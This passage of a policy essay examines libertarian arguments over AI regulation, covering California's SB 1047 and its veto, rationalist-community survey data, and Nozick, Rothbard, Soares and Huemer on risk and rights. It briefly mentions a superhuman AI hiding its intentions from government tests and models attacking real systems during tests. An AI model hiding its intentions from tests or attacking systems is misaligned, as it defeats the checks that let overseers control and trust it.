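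Mowshowitz replies that reasonable care is already the default standard in American negligence law, and that the alternatives are worse for developers. Legislators could have written a fixed checklist, which would soon go out of date, or imposed strict liability, under which care is no defence. R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* argued after the veto that targeted regulation and lawsuits were the better way to handle AI. Mowshowitz's reply is awkward for that position because most of those lawsuits would depend on the same vague word, "reasonable".

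The bill did add to ordinary lawsuits, however, by letting the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before a critical harm had occurred or become imminent. Brookings says the attorney general could sue only after that point, but the final text puts that kind of limit on fines, not injunctions. A judge might therefore have had to decide what careful AI development looked like before anyone had been hurt, while a company waited to release its model. Mowshowitz expected courts to grant such orders only in dire cases. Even so, the missing standards mattered more for injunctions than in a lawsuit over a past injury.

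Courts would also have compared each company's safety plan with those of its rivals. Another commenter on Aaronson's post, Neil, pointed out that the safest legal strategy would be to copy the other companies' plans. If the shared plan had a flaw, every company would fail in the same way. This is a version of Hayek's worry about central knowledge, and none of the bill's defenders answered it well. Publishing the plans might have let outsiders find the flaw, but it would also have made copying easier.

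Cost was a weaker objection. Traders in a small prediction market that Mowshowitz set up saw an 81 per cent chance that an annual audit would be available for under $500,000. A $500,000 audit would be half a per cent of the computing cost of the cheapest model the bill covered.

### The regulator and the state's role

Ball feared that the Frontier Model Division would hire the wrong people and give in to lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups that AI threatened. Amendments in the California State Assembly placed the division under a board in the summer, and the August round of amendments abolished the division. Mowshowitz considered the objection moot. Ball answered that the board was effectively the same body and that its guidance would become rules.

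The final text gives each of them some support. Developers only had to consider guidance, and the attorney general, not the board, would have enforced the law. But the bill gave the board little protection from political pressure. It barred the nine members from taking instructions from anyone, but the governor and legislative leaders who appointed them could dismiss them at any time.

Chau's prediction that the law would entrench large companies held up less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as Alexander noted in a later post on Astral Codex Ten. After August, its safety duties fell almost entirely on companies of their size. Start-ups could still have been harmed indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing models for them to build on.

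Rinehart and Ball both argued that the federal government should handle dangers of this kind. Ball noted that safety plans might contain classified material about weapons, which developers would have to show the state's attorney general on request. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, which answers much of Ball's objection. Aaronson replied to the broader argument for federal control that everyone would prefer a federal law, but Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. Two years later Congress still had not passed one, though it had a draft before it that would override state laws of this type. Rinehart also thought the shutdown rule violated the First Amendment, but no court had to decide this because the bill never became law.

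### The veto

Newsom's veto message of September 29, 2024 did not adopt the free-market case. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

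Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but rejected two of its critics' main arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. R Street still welcomed the veto as pragmatic and quoted his warning about curtailing innovation, though his complaint that the bill left out small models points towards a broader law.

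Alexander doubted that anyone held the governor's view, since opponents had demanded the exemption for small models and supporters had gladly granted it. He also mocked the idea of regulating uses instead of models, because a terrorist group that adapts a model for an attack will not follow California's rules on its use. That criticism is sound, but the governor's point about small models has proved stronger than Alexander expected, because DeepSeek's cheaply trained model would have fallen below a $100 million threshold. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains.

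### Were the feared capabilities science fiction?

R Street's coalition told Newsom in an August 2024 letter that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical". NetChoice, a trade group that signed the letter, complained elsewhere that the bill asked developers to gaze into a crystal ball. In less than two years, the risk of cyberattacks became hard to describe that way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it only to selected organisations. By that summer, models had attacked real systems during tests, and the federal government, despite its dislike of AI regulation, had restricted two companies' models because it feared what hackers might do with them.

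None of those events was a mass-casualty attack, so they do not refute the letter's narrower statement that nobody had yet used such a model to cause one. But the bill addressed what models could do before anyone used them that way. On that question, the critics were wrong about cyberattacks, and Mowshowitz was right to call the risk of a $500 million cyber incident "deeply non-imaginary".

Ball had been more careful than the coalition. He wrote in August 2024 that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the least restrictive ways to limit the harm, and he promised to change his mind if the evidence changed. He has since come to support some regulation of catastrophic risk. If Newsom had signed the bill, developers of covered models would have needed outside auditors from January 2026, three months before Mythos appeared.

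Ball's fears about officials have proved more accurate than the coalition's forecast about technology. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing a standard or its reasons, it used the kind of open-ended discretion he had warned about.

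## Libertarians who make an exception for AI

Dean Ball, who makes an exception for catastrophic risk, came to that view as a policy writer. Many others who are libertarian about almost everything except AI belong to an online community that originally wanted faster technology and less government. By 2023, its best-known member was calling for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs.

### From the extropians to LessWrong

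The extropians were technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and their mailing list started in 1991. Their early principles included "spontaneous order", a term associated with Hayek that means order arising without a planner, and some members wanted no state at all. Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote to the list in the 1990s. More later proposed a "proactionary principle" to protect the freedom to innovate. This principle has much in common with Thierer's permissionless innovation.

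Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, when he was 20, to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years he had decided that such an AI would probably be deadly unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals, and the institute turned to that problem. His view of government had not changed, and he still expected a small private group to do the work.

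In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning. Hanson's position at George Mason University and praise from his colleague Bryan Caplan brought it libertarian readers. Patri Friedman, a libertarian activist and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, was an early contributor. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new discussion forum, LessWrong, which became the centre of what its members call the rationalist community.

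In a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online debate journal, Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian". He said his view rested mainly on the factual belief that when someone has a bright idea for a government programme, 90 per cent of the time somebody will botch it or it will have side effects nobody considered. He added that he would not be a libertarian if politicians were honest, officials cared and programmes usually achieved their aims.

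### Thiel's support and his reversal

Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal, began funding Yudkowsky's institute in the mid-2000s and eventually gave it more than $1 million. He also backed the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that brought the institute's ideas to people in Silicon Valley.

Thiel later became a harsh critic of campaigns against AI risk. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, which newspapers reported from recordings, he said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and he gave Yudkowsky as an example. He thinks technology outside computing has stagnated for decades, and he fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a world government that promises them safety. Thierer made a similar objection to Bostrom's proposal for global surveillance.

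Yudkowsky's proposals give that fear some basis. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track sales of advanced chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He departs from libertarianism on only one technology, but his proposals would require extraordinary state power.

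### How libertarian the community is

Surveys do not support the common impression that most rationalists are libertarians. LessWrong has asked its readers about politics since 2009:

| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Libertarian | Largest other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45.0% | Liberal, 38.4% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | Liberal, 34.5% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | Social democratic, 38.9% |
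| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | Liberal, 27.3% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | Liberal, 32.3% |

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009 but not a majority. Their apparent recovery in 2022 may be an artifact of the survey. *2022 Survey Results* covers a small sample, and respondents could write in their own political label, which probably split liberals among several answers. When the organiser removed that option a year later, liberals outnumbered libertarians. All these surveys are voluntary, so they describe only the people who chose to answer.

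Most readers of Scott Alexander's blogs are on the left too. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), 58.9 per cent of the 5,335 people who answered the question about their politics were clearly left of centre and 31.9 per cent were on the right. *ACX Survey Results 2024*, from the successor blog Astral Codex Ten, covers 5,981 respondents. Nearly 70 per cent put themselves on the left, and liberals and social democrats each outnumbered libertarians. Those who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than respondents overall.

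A year later, another 5,975 people answered the survey, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, an analysis of the responses, groups libertarians with socialists and others in a residual category that made up 22 per cent of the sample, so libertarians were at most 22 per cent. It also found that 43 per cent of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35 per cent were worried little or not at all. The author warns that AI wrote much of the code for the analysis.

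The community probably seems libertarian because of its most visible members. On the 2017 survey's ten-point scale, where 10 is furthest right, people who never commented on the blog averaged 4.5, while those who commented many times a week averaged 6.3, though there were only 45 of them. An analysis of 822 LessWrong respondents found that people with stronger ties to the community were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist. The founders were also libertarians, and newcomers read their essays.

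Libertarians are rarer still in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety and whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. In the movement's 2024 survey, 7.3 per cent of respondents were libertarian and 70 per cent leaned left. Most people who want AI regulation because they fear extinction are therefore not making an exception to libertarian principles.

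### The reasons libertarians give

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, also founded Balsa Research, a small group that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act. That 1920 law requires goods shipped between American ports to travel on ships that Americans built, own and crew. On EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the free-market economist Russ Roberts, Mowshowitz said the debate about extinction is shallow because people assume everyone must be either for or against technological progress. Someone can want cheaper shipping and more housing but also want AI to slow down, if they think only AI is likely to kill everyone.

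Mowshowitz applies the same judgement to private choices. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he advises people who fear extinction to join an AI company only if they have checked that it does real safety work and that their own work won't make models more powerful. This advice doesn't depend on any view about the state. He supports regulation because he also believes that private conscience won't be enough when companies are competing.

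Ball's position on AI laws depends on their subject. In Hyperdimensional, he rejects new laws on "algorithmic discrimination" and "algorithmic addiction". He describes himself there as a classical liberal in thought and a conservative in his affections, and his conservatism makes him wary of grand projects to remake society, including libertarian ones.

Libertarians on LessWrong who support AI regulation usually start from the premise that regulation raises costs, discourages research and slows progress. Those are reasons to oppose regulating most products, because progress makes people richer and healthier. But someone who expects the next few years of AI progress to end in extinction wants to slow it down, and can support a rule without believing that officials are wise. Such a libertarian doesn't expect a government test to catch a superhuman AI that is hiding its intentions. The rule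 only has to give researchers time to solve the technical problem.

This argument answers critics who only point out that governments are clumsy, but it requires the rule to slow the dangerous work in particular. Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that it would, citing nuclear technology. Governments cracked down on civilian power while racing one another to build weapons, so regulation held back the safer use but not the deadlier one. An AI law that restrained companies but exempted the armed forces could do the same. Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt armies answers this objection in principle, but it also makes his proposal much harder to enact.

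### Is the exception consistent?

Some LessWrong readers are not surprised when a libertarian asks for regulation, because they expect people to betray their professed values. This charge of hypocrisy is unfair to Yudkowsky, who had said in print twelve years before his *Time* essay that his libertarianism depended on whether intervention does more harm than good. A person who opposes most programmes because they usually fail can support one that he has particular reason to think will work.

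High stakes alone do not justify the exception, because if 90 per cent of interventions backfire, a bigger problem makes the failures bigger too. The exception makes sense for Yudkowsky because he thinks humanity is already so likely to go extinct that a failed law could do little further harm. Suppose the chance of extinction is 95 per cent, and a law has a 10 per cent chance of halving it and a 90 per cent chance of making extinction certain. The law would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5 per cent to 5.25 per cent. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's distrust of government but accepts Aschenbrenner's 5 per cent estimate of the risk has far more to lose from a failed law, and should support only interventions with much better odds of success than the usual government programme.

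In the discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's essay, Richard Ngo said that people who put the risk at 10 per cent used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80 per cent, but he thinks the regulation the second group wants could itself cause a catastrophe. He quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, since their best hope is that they are wrong. Another commenter, Seth Herd, said many readers thought the situation so desperate that "merely rolling the dice to change anything would make sense", though he did not agree with them.

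Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still have libertarian reasons to oppose regulating it. Suppose that without regulation AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of turning out well. Suppose also that regulation would cut the chance of extinction to 80 per cent, but that in three-quarters of the futures where humanity survives, whoever controls the AI would set up a permanent dictatorship. Regulation would then reduce the chance of a good future from 10 per cent to 5. One commenter, Rudi C, said he would prefer human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose work anticipated Bitcoin, replied that he had arguably lived under totalitarianism. He supports a pause partly because he expects AI to make totalitarianism more likely and wants more time to prevent it.

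The more serious objection is that everyone who wants to regulate something sees their own cause as an exception. Members of Congress who passed the 1962 drug law had just seen what thalidomide did to newborn babies, and a libertarian who told them that regulation usually backfires would have sounded callous. Peltzman later found that the law cost patients more than it saved them. AI pessimists could be making the same mistake.

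Extinction is irreversible, unlike the drug law, which Congress could have repealed. But irreversibility alone is too broad a test to justify the exception. The loss of a species and the death of an individual are also irreversible, yet libertarians do not usually accept either as sufficient grounds for new controls. People who want the exception must also show that their rule would reduce the danger, and that the danger is likely enough to outweigh the rule's drawbacks.

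Yudkowsky's 2011 essay contains a useful way to check whether someone has done this. Rationalists ask, "Is that your true rejection?", meaning that people should give only reasons whose refutation would change their minds. Supporters of an exception for AI should therefore be able to say what evidence would make them drop it. A supporter who says a moratorium should end once researchers can reliably control superhuman systems has given a condition others can examine, but one who would keep the rule whatever the evidence has stopped reasoning as a libertarian. The exception should also apply to anything with the same features, such as laboratory research that makes deadly viruses spread more easily.

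Keeping an exception narrow is harder in practice, because a libertarian who persuades Congress that AI is dangerous cannot choose which danger it will legislate against. Maxwell Tabarrok describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

These arguments will not persuade libertarians who oppose coercion regardless of its results. For them, whether regulation is justified depends on whether building a dangerous AI already wrongs the people it endangers.

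### What the history explains

Yudkowsky's institute spent most of its first two decades on mathematics and recruiting researchers, and moved decisively towards policy and public campaigning only in 2024. Orpheus16, a commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay, recalled very strong cultural pressure against policy advocacy. He imagined a world where the community had attracted national-security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians" and people would have found it ridiculous to involve companies.

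Libertarian habits only partly explain the lack of early campaigning for AI laws. By 2011, about two-thirds of respondents to LessWrong's survey were not libertarians, and they did not campaign for such laws either. Few legislators would have listened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some people feared that telling governments about the power of AI would start an arms race.

People who distrusted the state did not always object to force. Some members of the community hoped for a "pivotal act", in which one team would use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A private group would then impose its will on the whole world, with less accountability than most governments have.

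The influence of free-market economics is clearer in the kinds of rules some members prefer. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that combining tests with required safeguards carries a high risk of regulatory capture, and might lead to a pause that exempts the large corporations that most need to be paused. He thinks there are better options than a general pause, but likes that a pause is simple and therefore harder to corrupt. His most far-reaching proposal, however, would put all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, which few libertarians could accept.

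The preference for rules that apply only to a few large companies fits a libertarian wish to leave everyone else alone. It has an equally good technical explanation, since the most capable models have needed so many chips that only a few companies could buy them. People with no libertarian sympathies support such rules for that reason.

This shared history also does not explain why the people involved disagree about the danger. Hanson came from the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, wrote for the same blog and shared much of his distrust of government, but thought a sudden takeover by one AI was very unlikely. Thiel funded the early work and later turned against its conclusions.

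It may have affected their forecasts in another way. Critics within effective altruism have suggested that libertarian assumptions led people to leave governments out of their predictions, as though society would do nothing to slow AI as it became dangerous. In June 2026 a government that had promised a hands-off approach to AI restricted the newest models of two leading companies within two weeks.

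## Does risking everyone's life violate their rights?

The argument that building a dangerous AI system wrongs people even before anyone is hurt goes like this:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed.
2. Imposing a large enough risk of death on people without their consent infringes that right.
3. Building some AI systems imposes such a risk.
4. People may use force to stop infringements of rights.
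5. So the state may stop developers from building those systems.

Almost no libertarian disputes the first premise, but the right it describes is only a right not to be killed. It doesn't include a right to be kept alive, so someone who dies of cancer has suffered no injustice. This is a problem for Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation would improve the patient's odds, and nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people to consent to superintelligence.

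The premise also leaves out some bad outcomes. If AI systems gradually acquired most of the world's property through voluntary trades, those trades would not infringe anyone's rights, even if the result were bleak.

### Nozick on risk

The second premise is much harder to defend. The best-known libertarian treatment of it is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes rights as a boundary around each person. Nozick rejects a rule that would let others cross the boundary as long as they paid the victim enough to leave him no worse off. A man may think someone lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm, but he will spend the month in fear if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do." Paying the eventual victims does not compensate everyone else who was afraid. The rule also gives the whole gain from the exchange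 to the person who crosses the boundary, and no amount of money can compensate for some injuries.

Banning every boundary crossing without consent would forbid too much, because asking first is sometimes impossible or very expensive. One compromise is to say that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed threshold. Nozick could find no principled threshold. His tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, which suggests setting it at a penny. But if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of one cent, so driving to work could be a violation. Any higher threshold looks arbitrary. Nozick wondered whether it was a mistake to start from probabilities, but knew of no satisfactory alternative.

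He describes three ways to treat a risky act:

- People could prohibit it, and punish anyone who did it even if nobody got hurt.
- They could allow it if the person responsible compensated those he actually harmed, as liability law does.
- They could allow it if he compensated everyone he exposed to the risk.

Nozick thinks that paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairer than letting people endanger one another, but enormously cumbersome. For risks of death, he suggests a simpler arrangement in which people could sell, while alive, the right to any compensation their estates would receive if someone killed them. This fails for extinction, because no company would be left to collect the compensation, so none would pay for the right.

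The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a less demanding solution, which Nozick discusses. People might agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, because each gains the same freedom in return. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but all of them get to drive. Frontier AI fits this bargain badly, because a few companies impose the risk and a farmer in Bolivia imposes no comparable risk on them. Nozick noticed a similar unfairness to children, who may die of such risks before they are old enough to impose any.

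When people prohibit a risky act, they sometimes owe compensation to the person they restrict. Nozick gives the example of an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive, though he might never have hurt anyone. Because nearly everyone else drives, the ban puts him at a disadvantage, and the people it protects should compensate him. But people owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but possibly dangerous process, because he can still earn a living in other ways. An AI company forbidden to train one model is in the manufacturer's position if it has other products to sell.

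### The aeroplane and the 1 per cent risk

Nate Soares uses falling planes as an example of a risk imposed without consent. Suppose they give everyone on Earth a one-in-100-million chance of death each year, which is 80 expected deaths among 8 billion people. An AI system with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction would expose each person to a million times that risk, which is 80 million expected deaths. A person can put these two cases on opposite sides of the line between permissible risks and rights violations without knowing exactly where it falls.

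In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick assumes that the law may forbid someone to play Russian roulette on another person even with a gun of 100,000 chambers, though he would perhaps compensate the player if this were their only possible source of enjoyment. The example is a rough benchmark for which risks may be prohibited, and a 1 per cent risk is a thousand times larger.

The lack of a precise line matters more for smaller risks. An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and reasonable libertarians could disagree about which side of the line it falls on. Who draws the line then matters a great deal, because developers would want a lenient one and a frightened public would want a strict one. Nozick points out that running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette with enough chambers, and that people allow trains because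 they are useful. Somebody has to judge whether an activity is useful enough to justify its risk, and without a government it is unclear who would be entitled to. A legislature could set a limit in advance, while a jury could only judge each case afterwards, which would be impossible after an extinction.

### Rothbard's demand for an overt act

Murray Rothbard, an economist and the leading free-market anarchist of Nozick's time, would reject the second premise. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that Mises Daily republished, he insists that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it. He thinks any test based on risk is an excuse for aggression. His example is the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which supporters defended partly by arguing that drinking made crime more likely.

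In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard (1982) argues that the law cannot reduce risk overall and can only move it from one person to another. For example, requiring people to wait for an attack before defending themselves puts them in more danger from attackers but less from nervous neighbours. He also thinks risk is subjective, so nobody can measure it or compare one person's risk with another's. He concludes that force is legitimate only against an "overt act", such as pointing a gun. He also holds that a landowner owns only the air he effectively uses, so a plane high above a house is not trespassing. Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, likewise accepts the risks from planes and nuclear power stations, but he would not let individuals own nuclear weapons.

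Soares thinks a strict libertarian should reach the opposite conclusion about AI. If a neighbour wants to punch you, he can offer you money to agree, but if he punches you without paying, he has taken something that wasn't his. By the same reasoning, Soares considers it a form of theft for an AI company to gamble with people's lives without paying for their agreement.

Rothbard would answer that a punch is an overt act, but a chance of extinction some years from now is not. If a possible future harm were enough to violate someone's rights, people could demand payment for almost anything their neighbours did. This is a real danger when the harm is speculative, as Prohibition showed. But Rothbard's rule fails when the first overt act could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to defend.

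The rule also favours AI developers less than it seems to. Suppose someone points a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a stranger's head. Rothbard allows force against a pointed gun, so the stranger could presumably shoot first, even though the chance of death is only 1 per cent. A company threatens the whole world in much the same way if it is about to launch a system that, according to its own tests, has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

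A follower of Rothbard could reply that the company means no harm. Rothbard quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who says an act must be "more than 'risky'" and must aim at a crime. But in the same article Rothbard describes a man who fires at an attacker and hits a bystander by mistake. He says the bystander, given time, could rightly have shot the man in self-defence. If so, a developer's good intentions are not a complete defence either.

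Rothbard's liability rules create a problem for libertarians who would leave AI to the courts. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he wants plaintiffs to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant caused their injury, even in civil cases, and he does not accept statistics as proof. He would also hold only the wrongdoer liable, so an employer would not have to pay for an employee's wrongs. Under these rules, people hurt in an AI-assisted attack would probably recover nothing from the developer. *Bet On It Book Club*, a series on Bryan Caplan's blog, similarly objects that if a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove which of them caused an injury, so all of them can keep polluting.

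### Later attempts to solve the problem

Jared Warren, a philosopher at Stanford, defends Rothbard's side in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026). He quotes Rothbard's warning that once risk justifies force, "the sky is the limit". He particularly objects that Nozick would let people prohibit procedures whose risks are unknown, as well as those they know to be dangerous. Warren would replace probabilities with the everyday idea of an aggressive action. A robber who tries to enter a house is acting aggressively, but known robbers who meet for pizza are not, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely.

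Warren admits in a footnote that his test does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, which are the closest parallels to a careless AI company. Yet he would allow someone to kill a mad scientist to save the world. A developer who knew that a launch would probably be fatal would resemble the mad scientist. But most of the argument about AI is over developers who have not bothered to check, and they are more like the drunk driver, so Warren's test does not settle the main question.

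Warren cites other philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, David McCarthy and Song, who accept that endangering people can itself wrong them. On this view, a reckless developer wrongs people even if nobody is harmed. But nearly everything people do endangers somebody slightly, so the right not to be endangered has to give way when the risk is small or the benefit is large. This requires weighing risks against benefits, which strict libertarians wanted to avoid. Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher, criticises the usual ban on aggression for treating risk as all or nothing.

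Some natural-rights theorists would also set rights aside to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Nozick deliberately left open whether this is permissible. Such an exception would cover a machine about to destroy the world, but it is little help against a danger whose timing nobody can predict.

### Whether AI imposes the risk

Even if imposing a 1 per cent risk violates people's rights, the argument applies only to AI systems that carry a risk that high. Aschenbrenner's 5 per cent estimate covered AI as a whole over twenty years, and sceptics such as Hanson think some of the main scenarios are far less likely than that. If a developer thinks its next model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction and its critics say one in ten, they will disagree about whether launching it violates anyone's rights, even if they agree on how much risk is permissible.

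Nozick allows an organisation that protects people's rights to forbid methods of punishment that nobody has shown to be reliable. Applying the same rule to AI would make developers prove a model was safe before launching it, which is close to requiring a licence. Warren's objection to prohibiting unknown risks is strong here, because almost any new technology has unknown risks.

A company can also argue that it adds little to the danger, since a rival would soon build the same thing. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* discusses acts that are harmless one at a time but dangerous in total. Nozick thinks people have grounds to prohibit such acts as a group, though banning every one of them would be too strict. Deciding which acts to allow is difficult when millions of people are involved, but much easier when the danger comes from a handful of AI companies.

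### How much force, and whose

The right to stop a wrong does not permit every way of stopping it. Nozick suggests that the harm people may do in self-defence has an upper limit of

f(H) + r × H

where H is the expected harm from the attack, r is the attacker's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and f(H) is at least as large as H. A developer who had honestly tried to be careful might have an r near 0, but people could still use force up to f(H). With everyone's life at stake, this limit would be very high. Nozick's other condition matters more, because it forbids using more force than necessary. If a month of testing would remove the danger, the state could not ban the model for ever.

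Defenders also have duties to bystanders. In Rothbard's example, a man who shoots in self-defence and hits a bystander owes compensation. Yudkowsky thinks states should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. By the same reasoning, a government that did so would owe compensation to the families of any cleaners it killed. Self-defence is also a weak reason for restricting people who buy chips for harmless purposes.

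Nozick writes that anyone acting in self-defence may stop a high-risk activity. The activity he has in mind is private punishment by an unreliable method, such as consulting tea leaves. An individual who attacks an AI laboratory because of a forecast is also using an unreliable method, so others may stop him for the same reason. The power to stop a developer therefore belongs with a body that weighs evidence fairly. Nozick thinks a minimal state can do this without violating rights, while Rothbard denies it and Warren doubts it. Libertarians who already accept a state for defence do not need to settle this dispute.

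### Huemer's case for tyranny

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, used to think there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he describes one that he finds hard to answer. It is based on results rather than rights, and supports a much more intrusive state than the rights argument does.

He begins by estimating that if humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, 100 trillion more people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century would then mean losing 100 million lives on average, though most people would dismiss a risk that small.

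Huemer thinks freedom has made societies better in almost every way but has also led to more crime. Free societies could tolerate this because a lone criminal or terrorist group could kill no more than hundreds of people, or thousands in one extreme case. He expects technology to change that, because new inventions let people achieve more at lower cost, and people can use nearly all of them to cause harm, as the September 11 hijackers did with airliners. If the trend continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Huemer imagines an affordable gene-editing device that could make either a long-lived kitten or a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. An AI model that designed pathogens for anyone who asked would create much the same danger.

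He doesn't assume that people are wicked, only that they differ. If one person in a billion wanted to destroy the world, there would be eight of them. Huemer considers three remedies:

- Governments could tightly control the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons. But they may not foresee every danger.
- People could build defences. But destruction is usually cheaper than protection. When the Soviet Union considered missile defences, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would simply build more missiles.
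- Everyone could live under constant monitoring, government officials above all, so that others could step in when someone tried to destroy the world.

He then left a blank for a better alternative and asked his readers to fill it in.

Several readers replied that the state is the danger. One pointed out that small groups have historically found the state the best tool for ruining whole peoples. Huemer agreed that governments create existential risks, but thought individuals would create far more. He was almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it. He thought humanity would last many times longer if only the largest governments could, because nearly everyone in a large group wants to survive.

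This answers the fear that a government would kill everyone, but not the fear that it would rule them for ever, which would also be an existential catastrophe. A state that watched everyone could crush opposition before it formed. It would also have to keep watching for as long as the dangerous technology existed, so even a small yearly risk of dictatorship would add up. If a dictator had a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently seizing the system, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent.

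A reader called Yujiri tried to measure the loss of freedom. If tyranny halved the quality of 100 trillion future lives, the loss would equal 50 trillion lives. By that measure, a free society with more than an even chance of surviving would be better than a perfectly safe tyranny. Another reader argued that markets may undersupply extinction prevention because it is a public good, but that governments also fail, so there is no reason to assume a state would do better.

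Some replies in *The Case for Tyranny* try to fill in the blank Huemer left. One reader would make the sellers of dangerous technology heavily liable, so that they would check their customers. Another would monitor the technology instead of the people. Huemer expects users to disable the monitoring, but that objection is weaker for AI models that run on a company's own computers than for models that people can download. A third reader, Brian, thinks a technology that could kill everyone would probably first become able to wreck the internet or the financial markets, so people could wait for such evidence before giving up their freedom.

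Huemer's argument applies fully only when the means of destruction are cheap and widely available. As long as dangerous AI requires huge data centres, a government can control a few companies without watching everyone else. DeepSeek's cheap training run suggests that dangerous AI may not always require them. A libertarian who fears mass surveillance has a reason to accept narrow controls early, because governments may have only harsher options once dangerous models have spread.

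### What each view would permit

The views lead to very different powers. Rothbard would give his to private courts and protection agencies, since he rejects the state.

| View | Would permit | Would forbid or leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | Force against an overt attack, and damages for proven harm | Tests, licences or compulsory insurance |
| Warren | Force against an aggressive act, such as a deliberate attempt to end the world | Bans based on probability alone; careless experiments are unclear |
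| Nozick | A ban on seriously risky launches, with compensation for anyone it puts at a special disadvantage | More force than the danger requires |
| Soares | Charging developers for the risk, or shutting them down | Gambling with people's lives without paying them |
| Huemer's argument | Monitoring everyone, if narrower measures fail | Banning criticism of the government or abolishing private property |

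If a company's own tests showed a 1 per cent chance that its new model would cause extinction, Nozick and Soares would let the state stop the launch. Rothbard would find it hard to object to someone stopping it, given his remarks about pointed guns. If nobody had tested the model, Nozick's rule about unproven methods would offer the clearest support for holding it back, but Rothbard would insist on letting the company go ahead.

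## The case for a small, bounded state role

A libertarian who accepts that the state may stop a dangerous AI launch still has to decide what powers the state should have and how to keep it from taking more. Dean Ball has developed the fullest answer in the free-market camp. He starts from the premise that governments will not leave powerful AI alone, and Tyler Cowen and the Foundation for American Innovation's Samuel Hammond largely agree.

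### Ball's four reasons

Ball begins *Before Leviathan Wakes*, which he published on Hyperdimensional in the spring of 2026, by listing what he rejects. He opposes rules on algorithmic pricing and misinformation, taxes meant to protect jobs from AI, and most regulation of how businesses and consumers use it. He would also delete whole areas of existing law to make room for robots and driverless cars. He then gives four reasons for one exception, catastrophic misuse:

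1. Large-scale death and destruction are very bad.
2. National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state.
3. Companies have too little incentive to prevent harm far larger than they could pay for.
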